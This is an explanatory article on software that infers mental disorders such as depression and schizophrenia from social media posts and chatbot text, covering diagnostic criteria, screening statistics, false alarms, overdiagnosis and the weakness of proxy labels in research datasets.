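# Inferring mental disorders from informal online text: overdiagnosis, stigma and misclassification

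## What it means to read a disorder from ordinary writing

Informal text is what people write for ordinary purposes, such as posts, messages, schoolwork and conversations with chatbots, rather than for a clinical assessment. Software can analyse this text to infer the state of the writer's mental health. Researchers have built such software for depression, schizophrenia, eating disorders, suicide risk and several other conditions. The people whose writing is analysed have usually not asked to be assessed.

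Suppose a woman called Ruth loses shifts at work and quarrels with her sister in the same week, and on Friday night she posts "I'm so depressed, I can't do this any more." "Depressed" could name an illness or a mood, and "this" could be the job, the quarrel or being alive. A friend might know which from last night's phone call, or could ring and ask. A program that reads the post to infer a disorder must return an answer from that one sentence and perhaps some older posts.

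### What a diagnosis requires

To decide whether Ruth has major depression, a doctor would start from a written definition. *Depressive Disorders*, Coryell's chapter in the MSD Manual for health professionals, gives the criteria from the DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The patient must have had at least five of nine symptoms nearly every day during the same two weeks, and at least one of them must be depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure. The other seven symptoms are a marked change in weight or appetite, sleeping too little or too much, agitation or slowing that other people can see, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt, trouble concentrating or deciding, and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide.

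Besides being numerous enough, the symptoms must cause significant distress or interfere with work, social life or another important part of living, and the doctor must rule out other explanations. An underactive thyroid, Parkinson's disease and the effects of alcohol or steroids can all look like depression, so the work-up includes blood tests, although no blood test can confirm depression itself. The patient must also never have had a manic or hypomanic episode (a spell of abnormally high mood and energy). UpToDate's *DSM 5 TR criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) lists this requirement and the need for clinical judgement when the low mood follows a loss. The World Health Organization's manual, the ICD-11, has a similar threshold of five symptoms out of ten. According to *Development and innovation in the ICD-11 chapter*, the manual's wording is looser to leave room for judgement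 and cultural differences.

To find all this out, clinicians do more than listen to complaints. StatPearls' *Major Depressive Disorder*, a reference text for clinicians, describes interviewing patients about their medical, family, social and drug history, observing their mental state in a structured way, examining them physically, and talking to their family or friends. Talking to family or friends matters because almost half of patients, by its estimate, deny feeling depressed, and often a relative or an employer has sent them.

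A handful of posts can show some symptoms. Ruth's sentence is decent evidence of low mood on Friday, and people also write about sleepless nights, guilt and wanting to die. Timestamps also help. De Choudhury (2025), in *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes*, points out that questionnaires depend on recall, whereas posts record feelings as they happen. Someone who complains of insomnia on twelve nights out of fourteen has left better evidence of duration than most patients can give from memory.

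But few people post like that, and gaps are hard to interpret. A week of silence may mean withdrawal or a holiday. Impairment shows up only if the writer mentions it. Visible slowing cannot show up in a self-report, because by definition someone else must observe it. Posts don't include a thyroid level or the sister's account, and they show an earlier manic episode only if the archive goes back far enough and the person posted during it.

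Ruth's case has a further difficulty, which more text from the same evening would not remove. Coryell distinguishes depression from demoralization, the discouraged mood that follows a setback. Demoralization comes in waves tied to reminders of what happened, leaves room for humour, lifts when circumstances improve, and usually lasts days rather than weeks. A person in either state can write the same sentence on Friday night, and telling the two apart depends largely on what happens over the next two weeks.

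### Screening is a different job

A screening test is a quick check on people with no recognised signs of illness, meant to find those who need a full assessment. The usual one for depression is the PHQ-9, a questionnaire with one item for each of the nine symptoms. Scores run from 0 to 27, and 10 is the standard cutoff. When researchers compared it with clinical interviews, it correctly identified 85% of people with major depression and 85% of those without, according to the USPSTF's *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023). The USPSTF, a panel that advises on preventive care in the United States, recommends screening all adults for depression. It also says that every positive result should lead to further assessment to confirm the diagnosis, and Coryell likewise warns against diagnosing from a questionnaire alone.

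A program that reads posts can at best serve as a screening test, and it has less consistent information than a questionnaire provides. Everyone who takes the PHQ-9 answers the same nine questions, whereas posts cover only what people chose to write about. A patient who fills in the form at a surgery also knows about the test and has a doctor to follow it up, while someone whose posts are analysed may have neither that knowledge nor a doctor. If the program's output goes straight into a file, an email or a chatbot's next reply without an interview first, a screening result is being used as a diagnosis.

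### Three ways to get from text to a conclusion

The oldest technique is the keyword list. A program checks each new post for words and phrases that seem to suggest a disorder, such as "depressed" or "want to die". Samaritans Radar, a short-lived Twitter app of 2014, worked from a list of phrases. A refinement gives each word a score or a category, so that the program can estimate how negative a text is overall. Psychologists had compiled a dictionary for estimating mood this way by 1989. Keyword lists need few resources, and anyone can inspect them. Ruth's post would match, but so would "so depressed that the season is over" and "my sister isn't depressed, she's just tired". A post like "haven't slept since Tuesday, what's the point" might not match.

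A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort people or texts into categories. *Social Media for Mental Health* (Kamarudin, Beigi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. Researchers first collect posts from people with and without the condition. Since they seldom have medical records, they tend to rely on proxy labels, which are stand-ins for a diagnosis, such as a post containing "I was diagnosed with depression". They then clean the text, split it into words, and turn the words into numbers. The simplest method, the "bag of words", counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order. An algorithm then searches for the weights that best separate the two groups, and the researchers test the classifier on people whose data it has not processed.

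Logistic regression, one of the common algorithms, shows what the weights do. If *x₁, x₂, …* are the word counts and *w₁, w₂, …* the learned weights, the program computes a score and squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

*z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …*  and  *p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting value *b* is −2.0, the weights are 1.4 for "depressed", 0.5 for "can't" and 0.2 for "I", and every other word in Ruth's post has a weight of zero. She used "I" twice, counting "I'm", so her score is −2.0 + 1.4 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.3, which converts to a probability of about 57%. The program flags her if the cutoff is 50% but not if it is 70%. A person has to choose the cutoff, because this calculation doesn't determine it.

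Nadeem, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Depression on Twitter*, followed this method closely, using up to a year of tweets per person, a bag of words, and several algorithms that each estimated depression risk. Other teams have added features such as sentence length, the hour of posting or the number of replies. Chancellor and De Choudhury (2020), in *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*, reviewed 75 studies from 2013 to 2018, which used anywhere from 7 to more than 15,000 features. Of these studies, 63 sorted cases into just two categories. In 25 of them, the program classified posts and the researchers then applied the result to the account's owner, but evidence that a post sounds depressed does not establish that the person who wrote it has depression.

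With language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text, an operator no longer needs labelled examples and can instead write an instruction in plain words and paste in the post. The prompt in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) is typical. It describes the model as "an exceptional assistant", asks it to assess how severe the distress in a social media post is, supplies a rubric, and fixes the format of the reply, for instance the single word "Mild". *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts that include a standard depression questionnaire, so that the model works through recognised symptoms, and others that make it write out its reasoning before it answers.

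Unlike a word count, a language model takes context into account, so it will usually interpret the football season and the tired sister correctly. Its fluent answers can look very much like a clinician's note, but they call for some caution because they are based on the same few sentences that the keyword list was applied to. *Auditing Support Strategies* treats its own measurements as the model's interpretation of a user's distress, not as the user's actual mental state.

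### A label, a rating or an alert

Every technique produces one of three kinds of result. A disorder label names a psychiatric condition, as in "Ruth has depression." A distress rating grades how troubled the writer of a text seems without naming a condition, as in "Ruth's post shows moderate distress." A risk alert warns that a person may harm themselves or others and goes to someone who may act on it, such as a moderator, a school counsellor or the police.

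A distress rating, a diagnosis and a risk alert are different judgments, though people often talk about them as grades of the same thing. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026) compared language models with 321 people who rated Reddit posts as showing no distress, mild distress, or moderate distress and above. This design suits a distress rating, which concerns how other readers take a text, but it could not show whether any writer was ill. A healthy person may be in great distress the day after a funeral, and someone months into a depressive episode may post a calm question about bus times. A risk alert concerns something that has not happened yet, so even a perfect diagnosis would not settle whether the alert was right. The USPSTF also treats diagnosis and risk separately in ordinary medicine, recommending that adults be screened for depression but finding the evidence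 insufficient to say whether screening them for suicide risk does more good than harm.

### Kinds of error

Misclassification is any wrong label, whether the program labels a healthy person ill, misses an ill person or names the wrong disorder. A false positive is a person the program wrongly labels as having a condition or being at risk of one, and a false negative is a person who has the condition or is at risk of it but whom the program misses.

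Overdiagnosis is harder to define. The US National Library of Medicine's definition, reproduced in CDEK's *Overdiagnosis*, covers labelling a person with a condition that would have caused no harm if left undiscovered, and includes "medicalizing ordinary life experiences". The person gets no clinical benefit from the label. Carter, Rogers and colleagues argue in *The challenge of overdiagnosis begins with its definition* that the word means different things to different people and that each condition needs its own precise definition. For mental disorders, a workable definition is a label that may meet the formal criteria but doesn't benefit the person, because the trouble is mild or would pass.

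Ruth's post could lead to a false positive or to overdiagnosis. Suppose a program labels her depressed on Friday, but by Tuesday she has made up with her sister and is sleeping normally. The label is a false positive, because a clinician would have found perhaps two symptoms over four days. Now suppose instead that the low mood, bad sleep, tiredness, guilt and poor concentration last fifteen days and her work suffers somewhat. She meets the criteria, and a clinician who saw her on day fifteen would agree with the program. In the fourth week the symptoms lift, as they would have if nobody had noticed them. She has been overdiagnosed, and is left with an entry in her medical record and a prescription that did nothing for her. An interview would have exposed the false positive but not the overdiagnosis, because in the second case she did meet the criteria.

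Researchers can count a program's false positives by comparing its labels with clinicians' diagnoses, but they cannot count overdiagnosis this way, because some of the clinicians' diagnoses may be overdiagnoses. To find overdiagnosis, they would have to know how people fare with and without the label. *Overdiagnosis of Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder in Children and Adolescents* applies this standard to ADHD, counting a rise in diagnoses as overdiagnosis only if there is evidence that the additional children diagnosed gain no net benefit.

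A review for the British government faced the same problem in October 2026. Hits Radio's *ADHD and autism review finds risk of overdiagnosis* reported that its members could not conclude that overdiagnosis was happening at scale in England, but did see an increased risk of it. One of their examples was a very lonely student without major depression whose doctor prescribes antidepressants, when more company would have helped more. In June, the interim report of the *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* had already warned that underdiagnosis, misdiagnosis and overdiagnosis can all exist at once. A program that labels too many people like Ruth may still miss people who are seriously ill.

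Stigma means negative beliefs about people seen as mentally ill, and how others treat them as a result. Self-stigma means holding those beliefs about oneself. Both attach to the label, so a person can suffer them even if the label is wrong. Even in physical medicine, a diagnosis that turns a healthy person into a patient can bring fear, anxiety, trouble with insurance, and sometimes stigma, according to *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*.

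### How the field grew, and what its builders hope for

Psychiatrists were reading a Norwegian health forum by hand in 1999, but automated work on social media took off in 2013. That year De Choudhury and colleagues used the Twitter archives of nearly 400 people to predict who was at risk of depression before its onset, with just over 71% accuracy. Chancellor and De Choudhury counted eight papers in the field for 2013 and nineteen for 2017, most of them on English text and more of them on Twitter than on any other site. University computer scientists developed much of the technology, sometimes with clinicians, and Facebook adopted similar methods for suicide prevention. The field moved from word counts to neural networks that take context into account, and by 2024 researchers were prompting language models to screen posts. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Mental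 Health*, found 92 studies solid enough to review. Hu and colleagues describe the current frontier as the chatbot companion that remembers a user between conversations, and so could keep assessing the same person for months.

The motive throughout has been largely the same, to reach people whose illness goes unrecognized or untreated. Clinicians identify only about half of patients with major depression, by the USPSTF's figures, and 35% of American adults with a depressive disorder receive care within a year of its onset. Some of those who go without care write about their symptoms online. *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users* (Owen, Lynham and colleagues, 2024) describes a study from 2009 and 2010 that looked for signs of depression in first-year students' Facebook updates and then screened those who agreed. Students whose updates mentioned symptoms were more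 than twice as likely to be at risk, and they were reluctant to seek help in person. A program that detected such signs early might bring help before a crisis, at a lower cost per person than any clinic could offer. For that to work, the program has to be right often enough, and somebody has to offer care to the people it flags. Chen and colleagues found few studies that had evaluated language models in real healthcare settings.

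## Why accurate classifiers can still produce mostly false alarms

A classifier can be right about most people who have depression and most people who don't, and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. When a condition is uncommon, people without it far outnumber people with it, so a classifier that wrongly flags only a small share of healthy people can still produce more false alarms than correct flags.

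Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test leaves unflagged. The two figures of 85% for the PHQ-9 were its sensitivity and its specificity. Prevalence is the share of a population that has the condition. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have it, and this is the number that matters to Ruth once a program has flagged her post. One formula joins the four:

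*PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))*

The formula's numerator is the fraction of the whole population that is both ill and flagged, and the denominator adds the fraction that is healthy and flagged. *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives the formula from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

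In a group of 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom are depressed, a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would correctly flag 800 people. It would also wrongly flag 10% of the other 9,000, which is 900 people. Slightly fewer than half of the flags would be correct, and that share falls quickly as the condition gets rarer.

| Prevalence | People with the condition | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
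|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

A stricter classifier would produce fewer false alarms. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* puts the specificity needed for screening at 98% or more when a disease is unlikely. At 1% prevalence, a specificity of 98% would cut the false flags from 990 to 198 and raise the predictive value to 29%.

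Major depression belongs near the top row. Stevermer and Cronk (2026), in *Is Questionnaire-Based Screening for Depression Worthwhile in Primary Care?*, cite an annual prevalence of 8.3% in the United States. Undiagnosed depression is rarer, since some people with depression already have a diagnosis. The lower rows fit less common conditions and short-term risks.

The predictive value of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, varies widely between groups. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Depression in Adults (Update)* (2025) estimates that screening 100 patients with it yields 9 true positives and 13 false positives, a predictive value of 41%. *Screening in High Schools to Identify, Evaluate, and Lower Depression Among Adolescents* (Sekhar, Schaefer and colleagues, 2021) reports 15.2% for American adolescents. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening*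 (Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues, 2025) reports 63% for DISCOVER, a German online trial whose participants had volunteered for a study of stress and well-being. Of those flagged, 87% already thought that they had depression or might have it. The questionnaire's error rates also differ somewhat between adults and teenagers, but much of the gap in predictive value comes from differences in who filled it in.

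The problem is worst for suicide risk alerts, because suicide is so rare. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a review that pooled studies of these algorithms, found good results on AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random case above a random non-case (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Yet the predictive value for suicide was 6%, meaning that only 6% of flags were right. AUC can be high even when most flags are wrong, because it compares one case with one non-case and doesn't depend on how many non-cases there are. The review also considers an algorithm slightly better than the ones it examined, which is ten times as likely to flag a case as a non-case. Its flags would be right 66% of the time in a high-prevalence population, 17% in a medium one and 0.10% in a low one. These figures imply prevalences of about 16%, 2% and 0.01%.

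### Test sets that are half cases

Suppose the first classifier, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, is tested on 5,000 depressed people and 5,000 healthy ones. It flags 4,000 of the depressed people and 500 of the healthy ones, so 89% of its flags are right. That figure is correct for the test set, but a school or platform would be badly wrong to expect it to hold among ordinary users.

Many researchers test classifiers on roughly equal numbers of depressed users and controls. *LMILAtt* (2025) used 5,000 depressed and 5,000 "normal" users of Weibo, the Chinese social network. *WPG-MoE* (2026) used three datasets. The Twitter one has 1,218 depressed users and 1,273 controls, while the other two are about 16% and 11% depressed, which is closer to the rate in the general population.

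Ruth's score from the logistic regression example needs the same correction. Her probability of 57% equals odds of about 1.35 to 1. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of depressed and healthy people, those odds become 1.35 to 99 in a population where one person in a hundred is depressed, which is a probability of about 1.3%.

*Enabling Early Health Care Intervention by Detecting Depression* matched each of 70 Reddit users who had reported a depression diagnosis with 1, 3, 5 and then 10 controls to make the mix more realistic, and retrained the classifiers each time. With one control per user, MentalBERT, a language model previously trained on mental health forums, found 85% of the depressed users, and 66% of its flags were correct. With ten controls per user, it found about 1% of them, and 17% of its flags were correct.

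The fall in sensitivity is separate from the effect of the arithmetic. A classifier trained mostly on healthy users can be right most of the time by calling nearly everyone healthy, so the retrained model made very few false alarms but missed almost every case. With only 70 depressed users in the sample, the exact percentages deserve little weight.

If a dataset has ten controls for every case, a program that flags nobody would be 91% accurate. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor summary, but *An in-depth exploration of machine learning methods for mental health state detection* found that researchers often report only accuracy or AUC. Of the 201 papers reviewed in *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, 60 discuss the imbalance between cases and non-cases, usually as a problem to fix by resampling or reweighting the data. Those techniques can help a classifier learn from rare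 cases, but they don't change how many people on a platform are healthy.

### Scanning the same people every week

People fill in a questionnaire occasionally, whereas software can rescan an account every week. Suppose a program wrongly flags 1% of healthy users each week. If the weekly results were independent, about 59% of healthy users (0.99⁵²) would go a year without a flag, and the other 41% would receive at least one false flag.

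A classifier's errors about one person are not independent from week to week, because the same person with the same habits writes the posts. In the Reddit experiment, one healthy user wrote a great deal about God and Jesus, in words that overlapped with the vocabulary of the depressed group. Three language models each labelled this person depressed with a probability above 90%. Another healthy user, who had written just 258 words in twelve weeks, with "food", "cat", "tooth" and "pain" among the prominent ones, scored 96%. The error about the religious user will probably recur for as long as that person keeps posting about religion, while the error about the user in pain might disappear once the pain stops.

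If the same people were wrongly flagged every week, the yearly figure would stay at 1%, and each of them would be flagged 52 times. Any real system's figure would fall between 1% and 41%. Correlated errors therefore affect fewer users but are harder on each of them, because an operator may take the fifth flag as confirmation of the first four when it is the same mistake repeated.

Frequent scanning also raises the proportion of false alarms, because each risk alert covers a shorter period and fewer people die by suicide in a day than in a year. *Suicide risk assessment* models this for patients recently discharged from psychiatric care, a group at unusually high risk. Predictions covering a year would produce about 77 false positives for each correct one, and predictions covering a single day would produce 4,600 or more. The one-day figure counts an alert about someone who dies three months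 later as a false positive, but it is the relevant figure for deciding whether to send the police that night.

### A second look by a person

The main reply to this problem is that a human can check each flag before anyone acts on it. At 1% prevalence, the classifier produces 80 true flags and 990 false ones among 10,000 people. Suppose the reviewer has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and makes errors independently of the classifier. The reviewer keeps 72 of the true flags and 99 of the false ones, so the positive predictive value rises from 7.5% to about 42%. The review step requires 1,070 reviews and misses eight more cases, on top of the 20 the classifier missed.

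That is a big improvement, but it assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the program's. The 990 are the healthy people whose writing most resembles that of ill people, so a reviewer who reads the same sentences will find many of them worrying too. If half of the 990 looked ill to the reviewer (an invented figure), 495 false flags would remain and the predictive value would rise to only 13%. A reviewer who rereads Ruth's Friday post may interpret it better than the program did, but still can't tell whether "this" meant the job or being alive. Phoning her would provide new evidence. When OpenAI has staff review flagged conversations, the review's usefulness depends partly on what they can learn beyond the transcript.

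It is also generous to assume that a reviewer is 90% accurate. *Swiss GPs' preferences for antidepressant treatment in mild depression* cites a meta-analysis in which only 42% of the patients whom GPs diagnosed with depression actually had it, even though the GPs saw them in person. (The match with the 42% above is a coincidence.)

Sekhar and colleagues tested a two-stage check in 14 Pennsylvania high schools. Among 6,473 students in the grades assigned to universal screening, the first stage flagged 1,026, mostly through the PHQ-9. School teams that included mental health staff then confirmed that 233 needed follow-up, and 80 started treatment or a support service. In the comparison grades, staff referred only students whose behaviour worried them. They referred 200, of whom 64 were confirmed to need follow-up and 35 started treatment or a support service. Screening roughly doubled the number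 of students who got help but flagged about five times as many.

Not all of the 793 students whom the teams did not confirm were false alarms, because in most unconfirmed cases across the trial the teams documented only a referral or a meeting. Some confirmed students did not start treatment. Of these, 45% lacked a parent's permission and 34% were already in treatment.

### Finding trouble that would have passed

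So far, a flag has counted as a success whenever the person has the disorder. Overdiagnosis is a separate problem that better sensitivity or specificity would not solve.

Among 10,000 people at 1% prevalence, a perfect detector would flag exactly the 100 who meet the criteria for depression. *Remission in Depression and Associated Factors at Different Assessment Times* cites a meta-analysis of depressed primary care patients whose doctors had not diagnosed them. About a quarter had recovered within three months, a third within six and half within twelve. If the 100 are like those patients, around 50 would recover within a year even if nobody noticed them. In the fifteen-day version of her case, Ruth is one of those 50, and the detector flags her on day fifteen. *One-year recovery rates for young people with depression and/or anxiety* estimates that 54% of young people with symptoms of depression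 or anxiety recover within a year without specific treatment.

That doesn't mean half of the flags are overdiagnoses. A year is a long time to be depressed, treatment might have shortened it, and nobody can say in advance which half will recover. Even minor depression is likely to persist in older adults, according to the same review. The evidence on missed patients is also mixed. *Case-finding for depression in primary care (CAIRO)* describes a World Health Organization study in 15 cities, where patients whose depression went unrecognised had milder symptoms and did no worse than those whose depression was recognised. It adds that later studies found doctors still miss a significant minority who might benefit from treatment.

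Calling a detector "perfect" also assumes an agreed line between illness and health. Vitiello, Mykletun and colleagues (2026) report in *Psychiatric diagnosis on the edge* that ADHD diagnosis rates in Norway varied about tenfold between the areas served by different child mental health clinics, although symptoms in the population did not vary significantly. They suspect that clinicians differ in how readily they interpret behaviour as ADHD. A detector that perfectly reproduced one clinic's diagnoses would appear very inaccurate at another.

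### The dispute over screening for depression

Doctors have argued for years over whether using questionnaires to find more depression does people good. The USPSTF's statement, *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023), concludes with moderate certainty that screening adults has a moderate net benefit. The Canadian panel makes a strong recommendation against screening with a questionnaire and a cutoff score, except for people who have a history of mental disorder or whose doctor already suspects one. Britain doesn't recommend population screening, partly because, as *Case-finding for depression* notes, false positives outnumber true positives.

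Stevermer and Cronk attribute the disagreement largely to which trials each panel included. Stevermer was a member of the USPSTF at the time. The American panel included 17 trials with 18,437 participants, in which screening lowered the odds of still being depressed by 40% and raised the odds of remission by 58%. With a 40% reduction in odds, if half of an unscreened group remained depressed, about 37% of a screened group would. The Canadian panel included three trials with 3,804 participants and found no significant change in symptoms or quality of life. Only one trial, of new mothers in Hong Kong, was in both sets. The other two Canadian trials enrolled patients with osteoarthritis or acute heart disease, whom the American panel considered too unlike ordinary primary care patients.

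The Canadian evidence is limited, and the task force rates the overall evidence as very low in certainty. But most of the American trials show the benefit of telling a clinician the results, sometimes with extra support for the patient's care, rather than of screening itself. In 13 of the 17, everyone filled in the questionnaire, and only the clinicians treating the intervention group saw the results. Only the other four compared screening with no screening.

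Evidence on harm is scarcer. None of the trials the Canadians included measured false positives, overdiagnosis or overtreatment, and their warning about these was based on the questionnaire's error rates. *Potential mental health-related harms associated with the universal screening* (Braund, Baker and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of screening among 1,802 Australian students. Those who got the intensive version, with follow-up matched to their symptoms, scored no worse on measures of distress and stigma than those who got a light version, and fewer of them went without help they felt they needed. Because both groups were screened, the trial can't detect harms that the two versions share.

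The DISCOVER trial comes closest to what a text-reading program might do, because software delivered the result without a clinician. It randomly assigned 1,178 people who had screened positive to receive standard feedback, personally tailored feedback or none. *The efficacy of automated feedback after internet-based depression screening* reports that six months later PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 3.5 points with standard feedback, 3.7 with tailored feedback and 3.4 with none. Feedback did not lead more people to seek help. Some of the improvement in all three groups probably occurred because people selected for high scores tend to score lower the next time. *Patient involvement in developing a patient‐targeted feedback intervention after depression screening* reports that in an earlier trial of heart patients, written feedback after screening did reduce depression at six months.

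Sikorski and colleagues then checked the DISCOVER data for harm. Between 3.5% and 4.9% of participants in each group had received a depression diagnosis although they had not met the criteria at the start, and feedback did not significantly change this rate. The researchers took this to refute the claim that online screening leads to needless treatment. The result is reassuring, but feedback hardly changed who sought care, so it had little chance to cause treatment of any kind, needed or not.

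More worryingly, suicidal thoughts had worsened after a month in 12.3% of those who got standard feedback and 6.4% of those who got none. The gap had mostly closed by six months and could be due to chance, because so many outcomes were tested, but the researchers say they cannot rule out a real effect.

Even the American position gives little support to scanning posts, because its evidence comes from clinics where someone who could offer treatment received the result.

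### Setting the threshold

Where to set a program's cutoff depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *M* be the cost of missing an ill person and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Flagging someone whose probability of illness is *p* makes sense when the expected cost of staying silent, *p × M*, exceeds the expected cost of flagging, *(1 − p) × F*. Rearranged, the rule is to flag when

*p > F / (F + M)*

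If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%. If a miss is nine times worse, the cutoff drops to 10%, and if it is 99 times worse, to 1%. A cutoff of 70%, at which Ruth was no longer flagged, implies that a false alarm is more than twice as bad as a miss. The rule only works if *p* is a realistic probability for the population in question, which Ruth's 57% was not.

*Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* measures the trade-off between missed deaths and false alarms. Flagging the 5% of discharged veterans with the highest scores would catch 45% of those who died by suicide within 180 days, and 1.6% of the flags would be correct. Flagging the top 20% would catch 91%, but only 0.8% of the flags would be correct. That is 120 false alarms for each correctly predicted death, which might well be acceptable if a flag led to a phone call from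 a nurse but would not be if it led to involuntary admission.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. The cancer review makes the same point about medical tests, where a positive result may lead to a skin biopsy or to abdominal surgery. A chatbot that shows a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it wastes a few seconds of their time. A disorder label in a school file may follow a student for years, and a risk alert may lead to a police visit.

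Missed cases and false alarms also harm different people. When the program misses an ill person, that person may die as a result, and the operator may face lawsuits or bad publicity. A false alarm does little harm to the operator, but it harms the person flagged and takes up the time of the counsellor who has to check it. The Canadian task force adds that unnecessary referrals harm patients with known mental health problems by using up the care available to them. An operator that weighs only the harm to itself will therefore tend to set the cutoff too low.

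## Tests of text classifiers against clinical diagnoses and questionnaires

The 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the arithmetic above were invented. Published results for classifiers often look about as good, but most researchers obtained them by checking the classifier's output against something else the same person had posted. Fewer teams have checked against clinical interviews, medical records or questionnaires, and their results are mostly weaker. In one test, the best of three classifiers built in the usual way did no better than guessing.

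### Labels that stand in for a diagnosis

Most teams have settled for proxy labels because patients are hard to recruit. Researchers who recruit patients have to work with a clinic, handle sensitive records and deal directly with people who may be at risk. It is easier to search Twitter for "I have been diagnosed with schizophrenia", which can turn up hundreds of accounts.

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, describe three kinds of proxy label then in wide use. An affiliation label marks people as ill because they follow an account or belong to a forum about the illness. A self-report label relies on a public statement of diagnosis. For an appraised self-report, clinicians also read the statement and some neighbouring posts, and discard the statement if it doesn't look genuine.

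Suppose Ruth follows a depression charity because her father was ill. If researchers label people by affiliation, they will count her as depressed, along with the charity's staff and any psychiatrists who follow it. If they use self-reports instead, they will leave her out but include people who are exaggerating or have diagnosed themselves. Clinicians who read the posts can remove some of those people, but they have no medical history to check and no relatives to ask.

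Proxy labels are also circular. Researchers use a person's posts to decide that the person is ill, then test whether a program can reach the same conclusion from that person's posts. People who announce a diagnosis tend to post about symptoms, stigma and getting help, while people picked at random mostly don't. A classifier can therefore score highly by separating the two groups by topic, without detecting anything about how ill people write on other subjects. The choice of healthy controls can make the task even easier. In 22 of the 75 studies that Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed, researchers assumed that people were well if they hadn't disclosed an illness.

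Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* that people who announce a diagnosis aren't concealing it, so they are probably unlike the undiagnosed people these programs are supposed to find. The paper also describes an attempt to avoid taking the label and the language from the same posts. Researchers took the label from a mental health forum and the language from the same users' posts in other forums. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right and has a maximum of 1, then rarely exceeded 0.5.

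Early studies relied mainly on proxy labels. Of the 75 studies in the 2020 review, 25 used membership of a community or network, 17 used self-disclosure and 10 used keywords. In 27, people read and labelled the material. Some were clinicians, and others were computer scientists or paid online workers. Only 14 studies gave participants a screening questionnaire, and one used diagnostic codes from medical records. Many studies combined methods, so the counts overlap. In 33 studies, the researchers accepted the initial label without checking it. They also very rarely reported sensitivity, specificity or predictive value.

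*Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter* (Di Cara, Maggio and colleagues, 2023) found much the same in a later and larger set of 164 studies, published up to the end of 2021. The studies drew on 119 adequately described datasets, of which only 16 contained independent information about whether the users had a disorder. Researchers had assembled the other 103 by searching for keywords or phrases, and 68 of those also had no clinical input on the labels.

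Recent studies still rely on self-reported diagnoses. *CNSocialDepress* (2025) offers a Chinese dataset for detecting depression risk, and its depressed group consists of 116 Weibo users who had disclosed a diagnosis in their posts. Experts annotated the material in detail, but their annotations can't establish that the disclosures were true. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) compares people who said on Twitter that they had ADHD or autism. No clinician verified those diagnoses. Only about 40% to 60% of the tweets that its software flagged for depressive symptom language actually contained it.

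In *MATCHA*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) built the largest of these recent collections, with about 46,000 Weibo users in seven disorder groups and a control group. They found candidates through the site's forums on each disorder, then used a language model to search the posts for explicit evidence, such as a stated diagnosis, a prescription or a hospital stay. For ADHD and autism, reports from family members also count as evidence, so a mother who posts about her son's autism can be labelled positive. When three researchers checked 200 posts by hand, they agreed with 88% of the model's positive labels.

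A classifier trained on this collection reached an AUC of 0.995 on forum posts and 0.932 on the same users' ordinary public posts. Jin and colleagues write that the benchmark predicts membership of a group "rather than clinical diagnosis". The second figure is more informative because ordinary posts mention disorders far less often, and the score barely fell when the researchers masked the remaining mentions. However, the controls came from searches for everyday words such as "breakfast" and "shopping", so the classifier may partly be distinguishing forum users from people who post about everyday topics.

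Researchers began to acknowledge these limits openly only after the method was in use. In *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 739 Reddit users who had said they were diagnosed with one of eight conditions. They cite evidence that models trained on proxy labels failed on real patients, and they decline to infer anyone's clinical status. They instead measure "language-visible burden", a property of the text that is closer to a distress rating than to a disorder label.

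### Schizophrenia classifiers tested on patients

Ernala and colleagues found the failure that Ma and colleagues cite. They built a classifier from each of the three proxies and tested all three on people whose condition clinicians had diagnosed.

The affiliation group was 861 followers of a Twitter account run by a schizophrenia support organisation, and the self-report group was 412 people who had tweeted that they had the diagnosis. For the appraised group, two psychiatrists read the statements of 635 such people, each with the ten posts before it and the ten after. Only 153 people, whose statements the psychiatrists judged genuine, ended up in the group. The controls were Twitter users with similar levels of activity, excluding anyone who had mentioned schizophrenia. This exclusion creates the circularity, because everyone in the self-report and appraised groups had mentioned it.

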